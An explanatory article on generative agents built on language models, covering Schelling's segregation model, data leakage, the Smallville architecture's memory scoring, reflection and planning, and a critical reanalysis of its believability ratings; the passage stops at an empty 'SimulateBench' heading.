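# Generative Agents in Simulated Societies and How Reliably They Reproduce Social Behaviour

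## Background: simulated people and what makes a simulation reliable

A generative agent is a simulated person whose behaviour comes from a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. The model receives a description of the person, some stored memories and an account of the current situation, and it returns what the person says and does next. Researchers put groups of these agents into simulated towns, markets and social networks and let them interact. Some want convincing characters for games and virtual worlds. Others want to learn how real societies behave, so it matters a great deal to them whether the agents act as real people would.

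The method combines two older lines of work. Social scientists have simulated populations of simple agents since the early 1970s, and designers of games and interactive fiction have tried to build characters that audiences find lifelike. The two groups define success differently, and it is easy to confuse their definitions.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents interact, so that researchers can study the patterns that form in the group. In their review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) compare this to a flock of starlings, which has no leader and takes its shape from each bird responding to its neighbours. Modellers call group behaviour emergent when it arises from the agents' interactions without being written into their instructions.

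The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he worked out by hand on a board. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 138 pieces of two kinds at random on 208 squares and gave every piece the same rule. If fewer than half of its neighbours on the surrounding squares were of its own kind, the piece moved to the nearest empty square where at least half were. At the start, 43 pieces had to move. Their moves left other pieces with too few neighbours of their own kind, so those moved in turn, and Schelling continued until no piece had to move. On average, the share of a piece's neighbours that were of its own kind rose from about half to about four-fifths. The share of pieces with no neighbours of the other kind rose from roughly 10 to roughly 40 per cent.

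The rule did not require segregation, since a regular mixed pattern, such as alternating diagonal lines, would have met it for every piece on the board. The outcome also depended on the exact threshold. When Schelling lowered the required share of similar neighbours from a half to about a third, only slight segregation appeared.

Schelling's model shows that mild individual preferences can be enough to separate two groups sharply, but not that they did so in any actual city. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that both might matter more than his own mechanism. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of American racial segregation. Agent-based models in general have this limitation, because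 different mechanisms can produce the same group pattern. As Larooij and Törnberg put it, such a model offers a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one.

Critics have long made two complaints about such models. The first is that the agents are too simple. They follow if-then rules or maximise some quantity, and they rarely have beliefs, memories or stories to tell. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams et al., 2024) gives the example of models of public opinion, which commonly reduce a person's view of a topic to a single number that shifts in response to other people's numbers. Defenders answer that the models are simple by design, because with so few assumptions researchers can see which one produces a result.

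The other complaint is that modellers do too little to check their models against data. They often chose rules that seemed sensible to them, and built each model for one purpose, which made the models hard to compare. Attempts to replicate published models mostly failed, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. When digital records of behaviour became plentiful in the 2010s, journals began to ask for models that fitted the records. Many models could not do this, and according to Larooij and Törnberg the field stalled.

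### What a language model adds, and what comes with it

A generative agent-based model runs its agents on a language model instead of hand-written rules, which addresses the complaint about simplicity. Each agent has a persona, written in ordinary prose, that describes its traits, history and relationships. It can hold a conversation, keep a record of it and bring it up the next day. A researcher can introduce an event, such as the discovery of lead in the town's water, by describing it in a sentence. An older model would have needed new rules for how each kind of agent responds. The agents may also behave in ways that nobody specified in advance.

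None of this supplies the missing checks against data, and Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may make the problem worse, partly because their mechanism is opaque. Anyone can read Schelling's rule and trace a piece's move back to it, but a language model's output depends on billions of numerical parameters, and readers cannot tell from a plain English instruction how the model will apply it. Ju and colleagues examined this by asking language-model agents to reproduce established mathematical models of opinion change, for which the correct behaviour is known. With the language models they used, some instructions produced close to the intended behaviour, but small changes in wording, or even in blank space, altered the result.

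Outputs also vary randomly, so the same input can produce different results. Researchers can measure this variation by running the simulation many times and reporting the spread. However, repeating the same instructions does not show how the results would change if the wording were slightly different.

Language models tend to write more politely, more eloquently and at greater length than people do. When asked to impersonate a member of a social group, they often produce an exaggerated stereotype. These biases can be the same in every run, so repeating the simulation will not reveal them.

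A less obvious difficulty is data leakage, where a model reproduces findings or events from its training text and this recall is mistaken for simulation. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, point out that the training text probably includes the social-science literature, including the experiments that researchers like to simulate. Their test case was a published simulation of the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. The pair gains points if the names match and loses points if they don't. After enough rounds, the whole population can settle on one name, although each agent sees only its own encounters.

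Barrie and Törnberg gave the simulation's description of the game to 14 language models. They asked each model whether the set-up resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and named the best move. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the agents worked out a convention between them or reproduced a textbook result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a model counts as aware of an experiment only if it names the phenomenon and accurately describes the mechanism.

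However, a model can recognise an experiment without replaying its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their own naming-game simulation. They found that the models took the description for a two-player game, in which the sensible policy is to stick with the first name that matches. A population that rigidly followed this policy would never agree, because different pairs would match on different names. They also reported that a small committed group of agents could overturn an established name, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a script towards a fixed ending. This is a good defence of the naming game, where the literature cannot determine which name should win. It is weaker for experiments with a famous outcome, as the reply concedes. In informal trials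 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, most models attributed their choices to the existing literature.

A language model can know a finding and still fail to reproduce it in a simulation. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested language models on 30 simulated experiments based on classic social-science studies. The best model scored 0.847 when judging the direction of the known effects, but only 0.453 when simulating people whose behaviour would show them. Researchers should test each simulation for leakage, but leakage does not explain every result, and a result can be wrong without it.

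### Believable characters

The other line of work comes from animation and drama. From about 1989, the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University tried to build interactive stories with characters that act on their own. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, explains that the group called a character "believable" if it seems lifelike, its actions make sense, and the audience can suspend disbelief. A believable character does not have to be realistic, and Mateas gives Bugs Bunny as an example.

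The group drew its requirements from books by animators and playwrights. A character needed a personality that showed in everything it did, emotions, drives of its own, and relationships that changed with events. It also had to pursue several goals at once and respond quickly to its surroundings. A character succeeded if the audience found it believable. Mateas held that measurements which leave out the audience make no sense for characters, and this is surely right for cartoon characters.

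Game designers pursued the same goal with hand-written rules, as in *The Sims*, where the player looks after a household of simulated people. Such rules work for a limited range of situations, but nobody can write a response to everything that might happen in an open world. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed using language models to overcome this limit. They placed their work in this tradition, compared their agents to Disney characters, and judged them by how believable they were.

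### Believability, repeatability and validity

Believability, repeatability and validity are separate properties. Believability is how convincing observers find an agent's behaviour, whether or not real people would behave that way. Repeatability is whether the same simulation gives the same result when run again. Validity is whether a simulation's behaviour matches the human behaviour it is meant to represent, closely enough for its purpose.

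A simulation can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a town has held a dozen mayoral elections, and a researcher wants a simulation that estimates the sitting mayor's share of the vote. In one version, the agents argue about bus fares over breakfast and change their minds for reasons any reader would recognise. This version is believable but neither repeatable nor accurate, because the mayor gets 35 per cent in one run and 80 in the next, and even the average over many runs is far from the real figures. A cruder version, whose agents recite one slogan, is repeatable but useless for estimating the vote, because it gives the mayor 90 per cent every time in elections where the real share was near 50.

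Validity on its own is harder to picture. Imagine agents that do nothing except print a candidate's name. Single runs stray by as much as ten points in either direction, yet the average of a hundred runs falls within a point of the real share in all twelve elections. Nobody would take these agents for people, and one run is a poor guide to the next. For estimating a vote share, the simulation does its job. (The average itself is of course repeatable. A claim of repeatability, like a claim of validity, has to say which result it refers to.)

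The phrase "closely enough for its purpose" comes from the general theory of simulation, which covers factories and fire departments as well as societies. Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, uses the term operational validity for whether a simulation's output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". On this view, a simulation is valid only for a particular question and under particular conditions, so modellers must establish its validity separately for each question. The imaginary election model estimates vote shares well, but that is no evidence that it can show how a rumour changes people's minds. Sargent also advises modellers to fix the acceptable range of error before they build the model, or very early on, so that they can't adjust it afterwards to fit their results.

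Two of the checks that Sargent lists resemble believability and repeatability. In a check of "face validity", people who know the real system say whether the model's behaviour looks reasonable. This is a stricter test than believability, which only requires an audience to find a character convincing. Sargent uses "internal validity" to mean running a model several times to see how much its results vary. Wide variation may cast doubt on the results, but it may also be accurate, since real elections are not perfectly predictable either. When outputs are random, researchers usually compare their average and spread with reality.

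Sargent says that high confidence in a model requires comparing its output with the real system's under several different sets of conditions. High confidence is usually out of reach when nobody can collect data on the real system. This is a problem for social simulation, which is often attractive because it can explore a crisis or a policy that has not happened yet. Past events are the obvious substitute, but using them brings back the problem of data leakage. If the twelve election results were in the language model's training text, a close match with them is weak evidence that the simulation can predict the thirteenth.

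Two studies from 2023 measured different properties of simulated towns. Park and colleagues ran 25 agents for two simulated days in Smallville, a town in the style of *The Sims*. They measured believability, chiefly by interviewing the agents and having people judge the answers. Xiao, Yin and Shan (2023), in *Simulating Public Administration Crisis*, put more than a hundred agents in an island town, then introduced lead into its water supply. They measured repeatability by running the same simulated day more than once and comparing where the agents went. Neither study measured validity by comparing its agents' behaviour with records of what real townspeople did.

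## How the agents in Smallville work

A language model keeps no record from one request to the next. For a character to remember yesterday's conversation, other software has to store it and include it in a later request when it is relevant. Most of the software Park and colleagues built for Smallville does this kind of work. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, as the language model because OpenAI was then offering the stronger GPT-4 by invitation only.

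One model generates the behaviour of all 25 characters. The pharmacist and the music student differ only in the text that the software sends to the model for each. Expressions such as "John decides" are therefore shorthand, as Park and colleagues point out, and don't imply that the characters have a will of their own.

### The persona and the map

Each persona in Smallville is a single paragraph. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. The paragraph also covers the neighbours John knows, two he has not yet met, and a colleague, Tom Moreno, with whom he likes to discuss local politics. When the simulation begins, the software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each statement as a separate memory.

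The pieces go into the memory stream, a plain-language list of everything the agent has perceived, planned and concluded. Each entry consists of a short text, the time it was created and the time the software last retrieved it. John's love for his family and the sight of an empty refrigerator are both stored as entries of this kind. As new entries accumulate, the character can move away from the paragraph that the researchers wrote.

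Many requests to the model must include a description of the agent, which the software prepares at regular intervals and reuses. The software searches the memory stream for the agent's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life, and the model summarises the results of each search. The software then adds the agent's name, age and traits.

Users can intervene in plain language too. The researchers wrote into the starting memories of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, that she intends to hold a Valentine's Day party. A user can also speak as an agent's "inner voice", which the agent tends to treat as an instruction. When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against another resident, Sam Moore, in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

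The model works with text and Smallville is a drawn map, so the model also needs a written description of the town. Park and colleagues stored the map as a tree. The town is the root, and it branches into houses, shops and the café, then into rooms, and finally into objects such as stoves and bookshelves. The software can turn any link in the tree into a sentence, so a stove attached to a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each object also has a state, described in words. If a user changes the state of Isabella's stove to "burning" while she is making breakfast, she notices the next moment, turns it off and starts breakfast again.

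Each agent has its own partial copy of the tree. The copy starts with the agent's home, workplace and usual shops, and it grows as the agent enters new places. It can be wrong, because it shows each place as the agent last saw it.

### One moment in John's afternoon

Park and colleagues show how an agent gets from seeing something to speaking, using the example of an agent named John who has come home early from work at 4:56 pm on 13 February 2023.

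A server tracks where each agent is, what it is doing and which object it is using. At each time step, the server moves the agents, updates the objects and sends each agent a description of the people and things within a fixed visual range. These descriptions become observations, the most basic entries in the agent's memory stream. Most observations are dull. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture at Stanford, Park (2024) gives the example of Isabella's memory stream late one evening, which records that Maria is chatting with Klaus, that a chair is empty and that Giorgio is playing the piano, and then records Giorgio at the piano twice more.

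John observes that Eddy is taking a short walk. The software searches John's memory stream twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a few lines: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for his class, and he likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music.

The software now sends the model John's summary, the time, the observation and these few lines, with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. Usually the answer is no, as when a painter sees her own easel and carries on painting. Here the answer was that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The software rewrote John's plan from that minute on and started a conversation, because the reaction involved another agent.

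To write John's first line, the model receives the same material plus his intention to ask about the music. John greets his son and asks how the project is coming along. Eddy receives the question as an event, and the software searches his memory stream for his relationship with his father and for anything related to the question. The model then writes Eddy's reply, in which he says that the work is going well and that the walks help to clear his head. They take turns until one of them ends the conversation. Each agent's lines draw on its own memories and on the conversation so far, so it can pass on only what it has seen, heard or concluded, unless the model makes something up.

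An agent's action is a sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", so the software also has to work out where it happens. For Eddy's walk, the software gave the model a list of the areas Eddy knew, including a park and a pub, and prompted it to choose where he should go, with a preference for his current area. The model chose the family's house and then, in further requests, the garden. Ordinary video-game code found a path and moved the figure along it. When an action involves an object, the software also prompts the model to describe what happens to that object. If Isabella is making espresso for a customer, the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee", and agents nearby can see this at the next step.

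A short chat between father and son thus takes a long chain of requests to the model. Simulating 25 agents for two days took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The chain can also make a run hard to repeat, because much of what the model writes goes back into an agent's memory, so a chance difference in one answer can change later ones.

### Choosing which memories the model sees

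Park and colleagues did not send the whole memory stream with every request, because it did not fit into the model's context window (the most text a model can take in at once) and because so many entries could distract the model. Summarising everything worked badly. When they asked Isabella what she was passionate about and supplied a summary of all her experiences, she talked vaguely about collaborations and a clean café. When they supplied a selection of relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the party.

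The software selects memories by giving each one a three-part score for a query, which may be a question or a description of the current situation.

The software scores a memory's recency as 0.995 to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of hours of game time since it last retrieved the memory. The score starts at 1 and falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Each retrieval resets *h* to zero, so a memory that the software retrieves often keeps a high score.

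The model rates each memory's importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the memory enters the stream. In the request, 1 means purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 means extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning a room gets 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets 8. The rating then stays fixed, even if a remark that seemed trivial turns out to matter later. *MEMOIR* (2026), a design for the memory of long-running agents, keeps updating the rating.

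Relevance measures how closely the memory relates to the query. A language model can convert a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The software scores relevance by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the memory's arrow and the query's arrow, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the query is about studying for a chemistry test, memories of the teacher should score high and memories of breakfast low.

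Since the three parts run over different ranges, the software rescales each of them across all the memories it is comparing:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The software then adds the parts:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights, the alphas, to 1. The highest-scoring memories go into the request, as many as fit. Park and colleagues present this as one of many possible formulas and report that it produced effective results. They did not fit it to data on what people remember. (Xiao and colleagues' island town uses another formula, in which Xiao and colleagues add a multiple of the importance rating to a single similarity score.)

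An invented example shows how the formula can go wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent whether there will be a Valentine's Day party, and the agent has three memories. In the first, last retrieved 24 hours ago, Isabella invites the agent to the party. The second, 5 hours old, is of a conversation about discussing the election at the party. In the third, an hour old, the agent brushes its teeth. Each cell below gives the original value, then the rescaled one.

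| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to the party | 0.887 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Talk about discussing the election there | 0.975 → 0.82 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 2.09 |
| Brushing teeth | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the request has room for only one memory, it includes the talk about the election rather than the invitation, even though the invitation is more important and more relevant. After a day without retrieval, the invitation's original recency score has fallen by only about 11 per cent, but because it is the oldest of the three memories, rescaling reduces that score to zero.

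The ranking also depends on memories unrelated to the question. If we add a fourth memory, of the agent watering a plant 48 hours ago, with importance 1 and relevance 0.20, the invitation is no longer the oldest. Its rescaled recency rises to 0.48, and it now ranks first, with a score of 2.48 against 2.17 for the runner-up.

Something like this happened to Tom Moreno. When the researchers asked him about Isabella's party, he said he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party, if it was happening. Park and colleagues explain that the software had retrieved his memory of what he planned to discuss but not his memory of hearing about the party. They do not give the scores, so the arithmetic above shows only one way such a gap can arise. Tom's memory stream did contain the information, so anyone judging his knowledge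 by his answer would have underestimated it.

Different weights might have prevented the loss of the invitation, so it matters which weights the simulation used. The paper's weights are all 1, and according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), so are those in the released code. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the formula for agents that write software. It gives recency a weight of 0.5, relevance 3 and importance 2, with a decay factor of 0.99 per step, and does not explain where these numbers come from. If one step counts as an hour, these values would put the invitation far ahead in the three-memory example, by about 5.0 to 3.7. Anyone repeating the Smallville simulation should therefore take the weights from the retrieval file in the public code, not from the paper or another author's account.

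### Reflection

Retrieval can only return what is in the memory stream, and a list of observations contains few conclusions. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with Klaus Mueller, a sociology student. They asked him which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he chose Wolfgang, his neighbour in the college dorm, because they had met most often, even though they only ever saw each other in passing.

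A reflection is a general conclusion that an agent draws from its memories and stores as a new memory. The software adds up the importance ratings of the latest events and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150. That takes 76 events rated 2, or 19 events rated 8. The agents reflected two or three times a day.

In each round, the software sends the agent's 100 most recent records to the model and asks for the three most salient high-level questions it can answer from them. For Klaus, one question was what he is passionate about, and another was about his relationship with Maria Lopez. The software then uses each question as a query for the retrieval formula, which can also return older memories and earlier reflections. Finally, it numbers the retrieved statements and asks the model for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight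 was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".

The software stores each insight with links to the records it cites. Later rounds of reflection can draw on earlier ones, so the links form a tree, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. After reflecting on his own long hours of research and on Maria's, Klaus chose to spend an hour with her.

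The links let a researcher trace a belief back to its evidence, which isn't possible with a language model's answer alone. However, the same model writes both the conclusion and the list of supporting statements, and Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements. A mistaken reflection enters the memory stream like any other memory, so the software can retrieve it for months of game time, and later reflections can cite it.

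Reflection also gives the retrieval formula more general statements to retrieve. The short sentence "Klaus is passionate about research" closely matches many questions about him, whereas each of the dozens of library visits it summarises matches only loosely. People who judged the agents' answers found them less believable without reflection.

### Planning

Planning keeps an agent's behaviour consistent over time. Without a plan, if the software gives the model Klaus's background and the time of day and asks what he should do now, he has lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. Each answer is sensible for the hour, but three lunches in a row are not. Park and colleagues describe this as sacrificing believability over time for believability in the moment.

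The model plans each agent's day in advance, starting with a broad outline and then adding detail. The first prompt contains the agent's summary and an account of the previous day, and ends with an unfinished list for the model to complete. Eddy's prompt introduces his plan for Wednesday 13 February in broad strokes and stops after the number 1. The model fills in the list with five to eight blocks of activity. Eddy gets up at eight, goes to classes from ten, works on his composition from one to five, has dinner at half past five and is in bed by eleven.

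The software saves this outline and then prompts the model to divide it, first into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's afternoon of composing begins with an hour of brainstorming and includes a break at four. In the most detailed version, he has a snack at 4:00, walks around at 4:05 and tidies his workspace at 4:50. This detail is meant to make the agents believable, since an artist who stood at an easel for four hours without moving would look like a machine.

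The software breaks down each block only shortly before it begins, because plans often change, as John's did when he saw Eddy. After a change, it writes a new plan from that moment on.

Every plan has a place, a starting time and a duration, and is stored in the memory stream with the observations and reflections. When the software searches for memories relevant to a decision, it may find what the agent saw, concluded or planned to do next. With a plan, Klaus eats lunch once, at Hobbs Cafe with a book, then works in the library and takes a walk in the park at three.

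Social events depend on all of these parts working in sequence. For a guest to come to Isabella's party, Isabella must first remember to invite them. The guest must then store the invitation in their memory stream, retrieve it at the right time and decide to go. Some guests did turn up, but Tom's answer shows how easily the sequence can break even when the earlier steps have worked.

### Later versions, and whether long context windows replace them

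The design spread quickly, partly because it is simple. In a 2023 article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, Joon Sung Park recalled many rounds of reducing a very complex idea to a simple diagram. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the three-part score.

Projects that use the design often change it. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), a simulation of travellers in Toulouse, keeps the memory stream and the recency decay. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates city traffic, keeps the scored retrieval but stores knowledge of places with other long-term memories instead of in a separate tree. Mesa-LLM, a library for building agent-based models, makes a more drastic change. Its memory module, which *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*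 credits to the Smallville code, ranks memories by importance and recency alone, and the module's notes list relevance as still to be added. In the three-memory example, leaving out relevance would give the party invitation and brushing teeth the same score, 1.00.

Changing the formula can also change an agent's character. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has an exercise in which students add a fourth term for the emotional charge of a memory and multiply it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. Agents with this change are more likely to recall bad experiences than otherwise identical agents without it. Researchers using such agents to study pessimism or distrust in a population would have to justify the 1.5 multiplier with data on people.

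Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained to select memories. In tests in a text-only village, they report substantially better retrieval and more consistent behaviour than with the usual methods. A language model scored the quality of the retrieved memories during both training and testing. The improvement therefore shows that the network learned to select memories that a language model scores highly, which may differ from what a person in that situation would remember.

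Current models accept far longer texts than gpt-3.5-turbo did, and two days of an agent's life might fit into a single request. That would remove one of the two reasons for retrieval. The other reason, that many irrelevant entries distract the model, may still apply to newer models. Cost could also still justify retrieval, since every request would otherwise include the agent's whole history.

*Measure Before You Manage* compared agents that read their full history with agents that read only a selection retrieved by an adapted version of the Smallville formula. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a recent model, and repaired software rather than simulating people. Over eight tasks, the agents with the full history read 2.14 million tokens (pieces of words, the unit in which models process text), and the agents with retrieval read 1.21 million. Retrieval was nevertheless slightly slower, with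 a median of 144 seconds per run against 132. One likely reason is that it needed 285 additional requests to rate the importance of memories. The token count excludes these requests. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the study had no valid measure of whether the repairs succeeded, so it cannot show which agents worked better. It is even weaker evidence about how to make simulated characters believable.

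Even if the full record fit in the prompt, reflection and planning would need a separate test, because Park and colleagues introduced them for reasons other than limited space. The repeated lunches might disappear without a plan, since the day's record would show that Klaus had already eaten. His preference for Wolfgang is less certain to change. All the evidence for choosing Maria was already in his memory stream, but the agent didn't draw a conclusion from the many small observations. Given the full record, a newer model might draw that conclusion unprompted, or it might again pick the person whose name appears most often.

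## Believability as judged by human raters

Park and colleagues interviewed the Smallville agents at the end of the two game days and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. They also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

### The interviews

The researchers wrote 25 questions, five in each of five categories. Self-knowledge questions asked for an introduction or a description of a typical weekday. Memory questions asked who someone was or who was running for mayor. Planning questions asked what the agent would be doing at a certain hour. Reaction questions described a surprise, such as a burning breakfast. Reflection questions asked for a judgement about other people, such as what an acquaintance might like for her birthday.

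Each question got five answers, four of them from versions of the agent system. The first version was the full system, the second could not use its reflections, the third could use neither reflections nor plans, and the fourth could use nothing in the memory stream. Park and colleagues regarded the fourth version as equivalent to earlier language-model agents.

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the fifth answer. A different worker for each agent watched a replay of the agent's two days, read its memory stream and answered in its voice. The first author checked each worker's description of a typical weekday, found four of the 25 sets of answers incoherent or out of character, and had other workers redo them.

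The raters were U.S. adults recruited through the online platform Prolific, and they spent about half an hour on the task. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent and could look up anything in its memory stream. They then saw one question of each kind, with all five answers, and ranked the five sources from most to least believable.

### Ratings and win rates

Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to match players in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe it in *TrueSkill* as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. Park and colleagues treated the five sources of answers as players and each rater's ranking as one match between them.

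TrueSkill assumes that each player has a fixed level of skill but performs better at some times than at others. A setting called beta determines the size of this variation. The system estimates each player's skill, written μ (mu), and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate, written σ (sigma). A new player starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.33. As results come in, μ moves up or down and σ shrinks.

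The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. The documentation of Heungsub Lee's Python package *TrueSkill* includes this formula:

chance that player 1 wins = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, so equal ratings give 50 per cent. With the default beta of 4.17, a lead of 4.17 points gives about 76 per cent.

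Park and colleagues published the ratings but no win rates, so the win rates in the last column below are a new calculation from their figures. They do not say whether they used the default settings. The calculation assumes they did, which is reasonable because the five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting value.

| Source of the answers | Rating (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | How often the full system beats it |
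|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 | |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

For the bottom row, dividing the gap of 8.68 points by 5.98 gives 1.45, and Φ(1.45) is 0.93. These percentages are estimates from a model of the rankings, not counts of the raters' choices.

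The full system clearly did best. Without reflection, its rating fell by about three points, and without any memory, it rated below even the crowdworkers. Raters still preferred the version without reflection to the full system about three times in ten, so reflection improved the answers only moderately.

Park and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test to check that the differences in rank were not due to chance. The result was H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The test is designed for separate groups of people, but here the same raters ranked all five sources, so Friedman's test would be the usual choice. If the published figure comes from 100 complete rankings without ties, Friedman's statistic is roughly 120, well above the 18.5 needed for p < 0.001, so the overall result remains significant.

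The pairwise comparisons are less clear. Park and colleagues used Dunn's test, corrected for multiple comparisons, and report that every pair differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers and the no-memory version, whose ratings are 1.74 points apart. They therefore report a significant difference between the two middle versions, with and without planning, even though those ratings are only 1.24 points apart. The test uses ranks instead of ratings, so the two measures need not agree exactly, but a mismatch this large is odd. A gap of 1.24 points corresponds to a win rate of 58 per cent, and a split of 58 to 42 among 100 raters could easily be chance.

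The ratings test the claim that each component is critical to believability. Memory of events made the largest difference, at 4.43 points. Planning made the smallest, and the study removed it only from agents that already lacked reflection. Interviews are also a poor test of planning, which is mainly meant to prevent behaviour such as eating lunch three times in one day.

### The effect size of 8.16

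Park and colleagues also report an effect size of d = 8.16 between the full system and the no-memory version, and describe it as eight standard deviations. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. A d of 8 would mean the two sets of results did not overlap, but a win rate of 93 per cent implies that they did.

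The problem with d is its denominator, sigma, which is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating. Sigma doesn't measure how much raters disagreed or how much the answers varied in quality. It also shrinks as the system sees more data, so the same preference would have produced a much smaller d after five rankings than after 100.

The arithmetic does not work out either. The usual formula pools the two standard deviations by averaging their squares:

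pooled σ = √((0.72² + 0.70²) ÷ 2) = 0.71

d = (29.89 − 21.21) ÷ 0.71 = 12.2

Adding the squares without halving them gives 8.64, which is closer to the published figure but does not match it. Rounding in the printed ratings is too small to explain either gap.

Beta would be a more sensible divisor because it represents how much performance varies from one match to the next. The gap of 8.68 points is about 2.1 times beta, which is still a very large effect, but beta is a setting that the researchers did not measure. The win rates are easier to interpret, and the figure of 8.16 is not comparable with effect sizes from other studies.

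### What the raters compared

The crowdworkers' low rating does not show that the agents were more believable than people, because the workers were playing characters they had just met and had not been chosen for skill at acting or writing. Park and colleagues say they wanted to compare the agents with a basic level of human competence, not the best that humans can do. A novelist who had spent a week with Klaus Mueller's memory stream might have been rated higher than the full system.

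The ablated versions all answered from the same two days of history, which the full system had produced. A version without planning could therefore draw on a sensible history that it might never have produced itself. For this reason, Park and colleagues argue that the true differences between the versions are probably larger than the experiment measured. They chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment tested only how well each version could answer questions about a given past, not how it would have behaved in the town.

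The version without memory was bound to do badly on some questions, such as who is running for mayor, because answering them requires having heard the news. Without access to her observations, the animator Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel, an acquaintance. With them, she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Other questions, such as what to do when breakfast is burning, require no such memories. Separate results for each kind of question would show whether the full system also gave better answers where memory was not essential, but Park and colleagues report only one rating per version.

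Reflection helped in a less obvious way. When the researchers asked Maria Lopez what she might give Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday, the version without reflection said she did not know what he liked, although the two had talked many times and her memory stream contained evidence of his interests. The version with reflection also had this evidence, and suggested books or software for composing music because he was interested in mathematical composition.

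The raters had no real person to compare the answers with. Klaus Mueller, for example, is a simulated sociology student, so there is no fact about what he would do if his breakfast burned. The raters could check his answers against his simulated past, but otherwise had to judge whether they sounded like something such a person might say. This is a fair test for a game character, but it cannot show whether real sociology students would answer the same way.

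### Invented details

Some answers included details that did not come from the simulation. Isabella Rodriguez correctly said that Sam Moore was running in the local election, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail the language model evidently took from the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

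Park and colleagues call such additions embellishments. They say that agents rarely invented a whole experience and more often failed to retrieve something they had stored. For example, the agent Rajiv Patel said he had not been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy.

Yuriko's embellishment would seem absurd to any rater who recognised the book. Isabella's sounds natural, since candidates do make announcements, and a rater would have to search her memory stream to find out that she had made it up. The raters could do this, but Park and colleagues do not report how often they did. A ranking by believability can therefore reward an invented detail that makes an answer more vivid.

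In a simulation meant to study how news spreads, the same detail could seriously distort the results, because if Isabella mentioned the announcement to a customer, the customer could pass it on as news.

### SimulateBench

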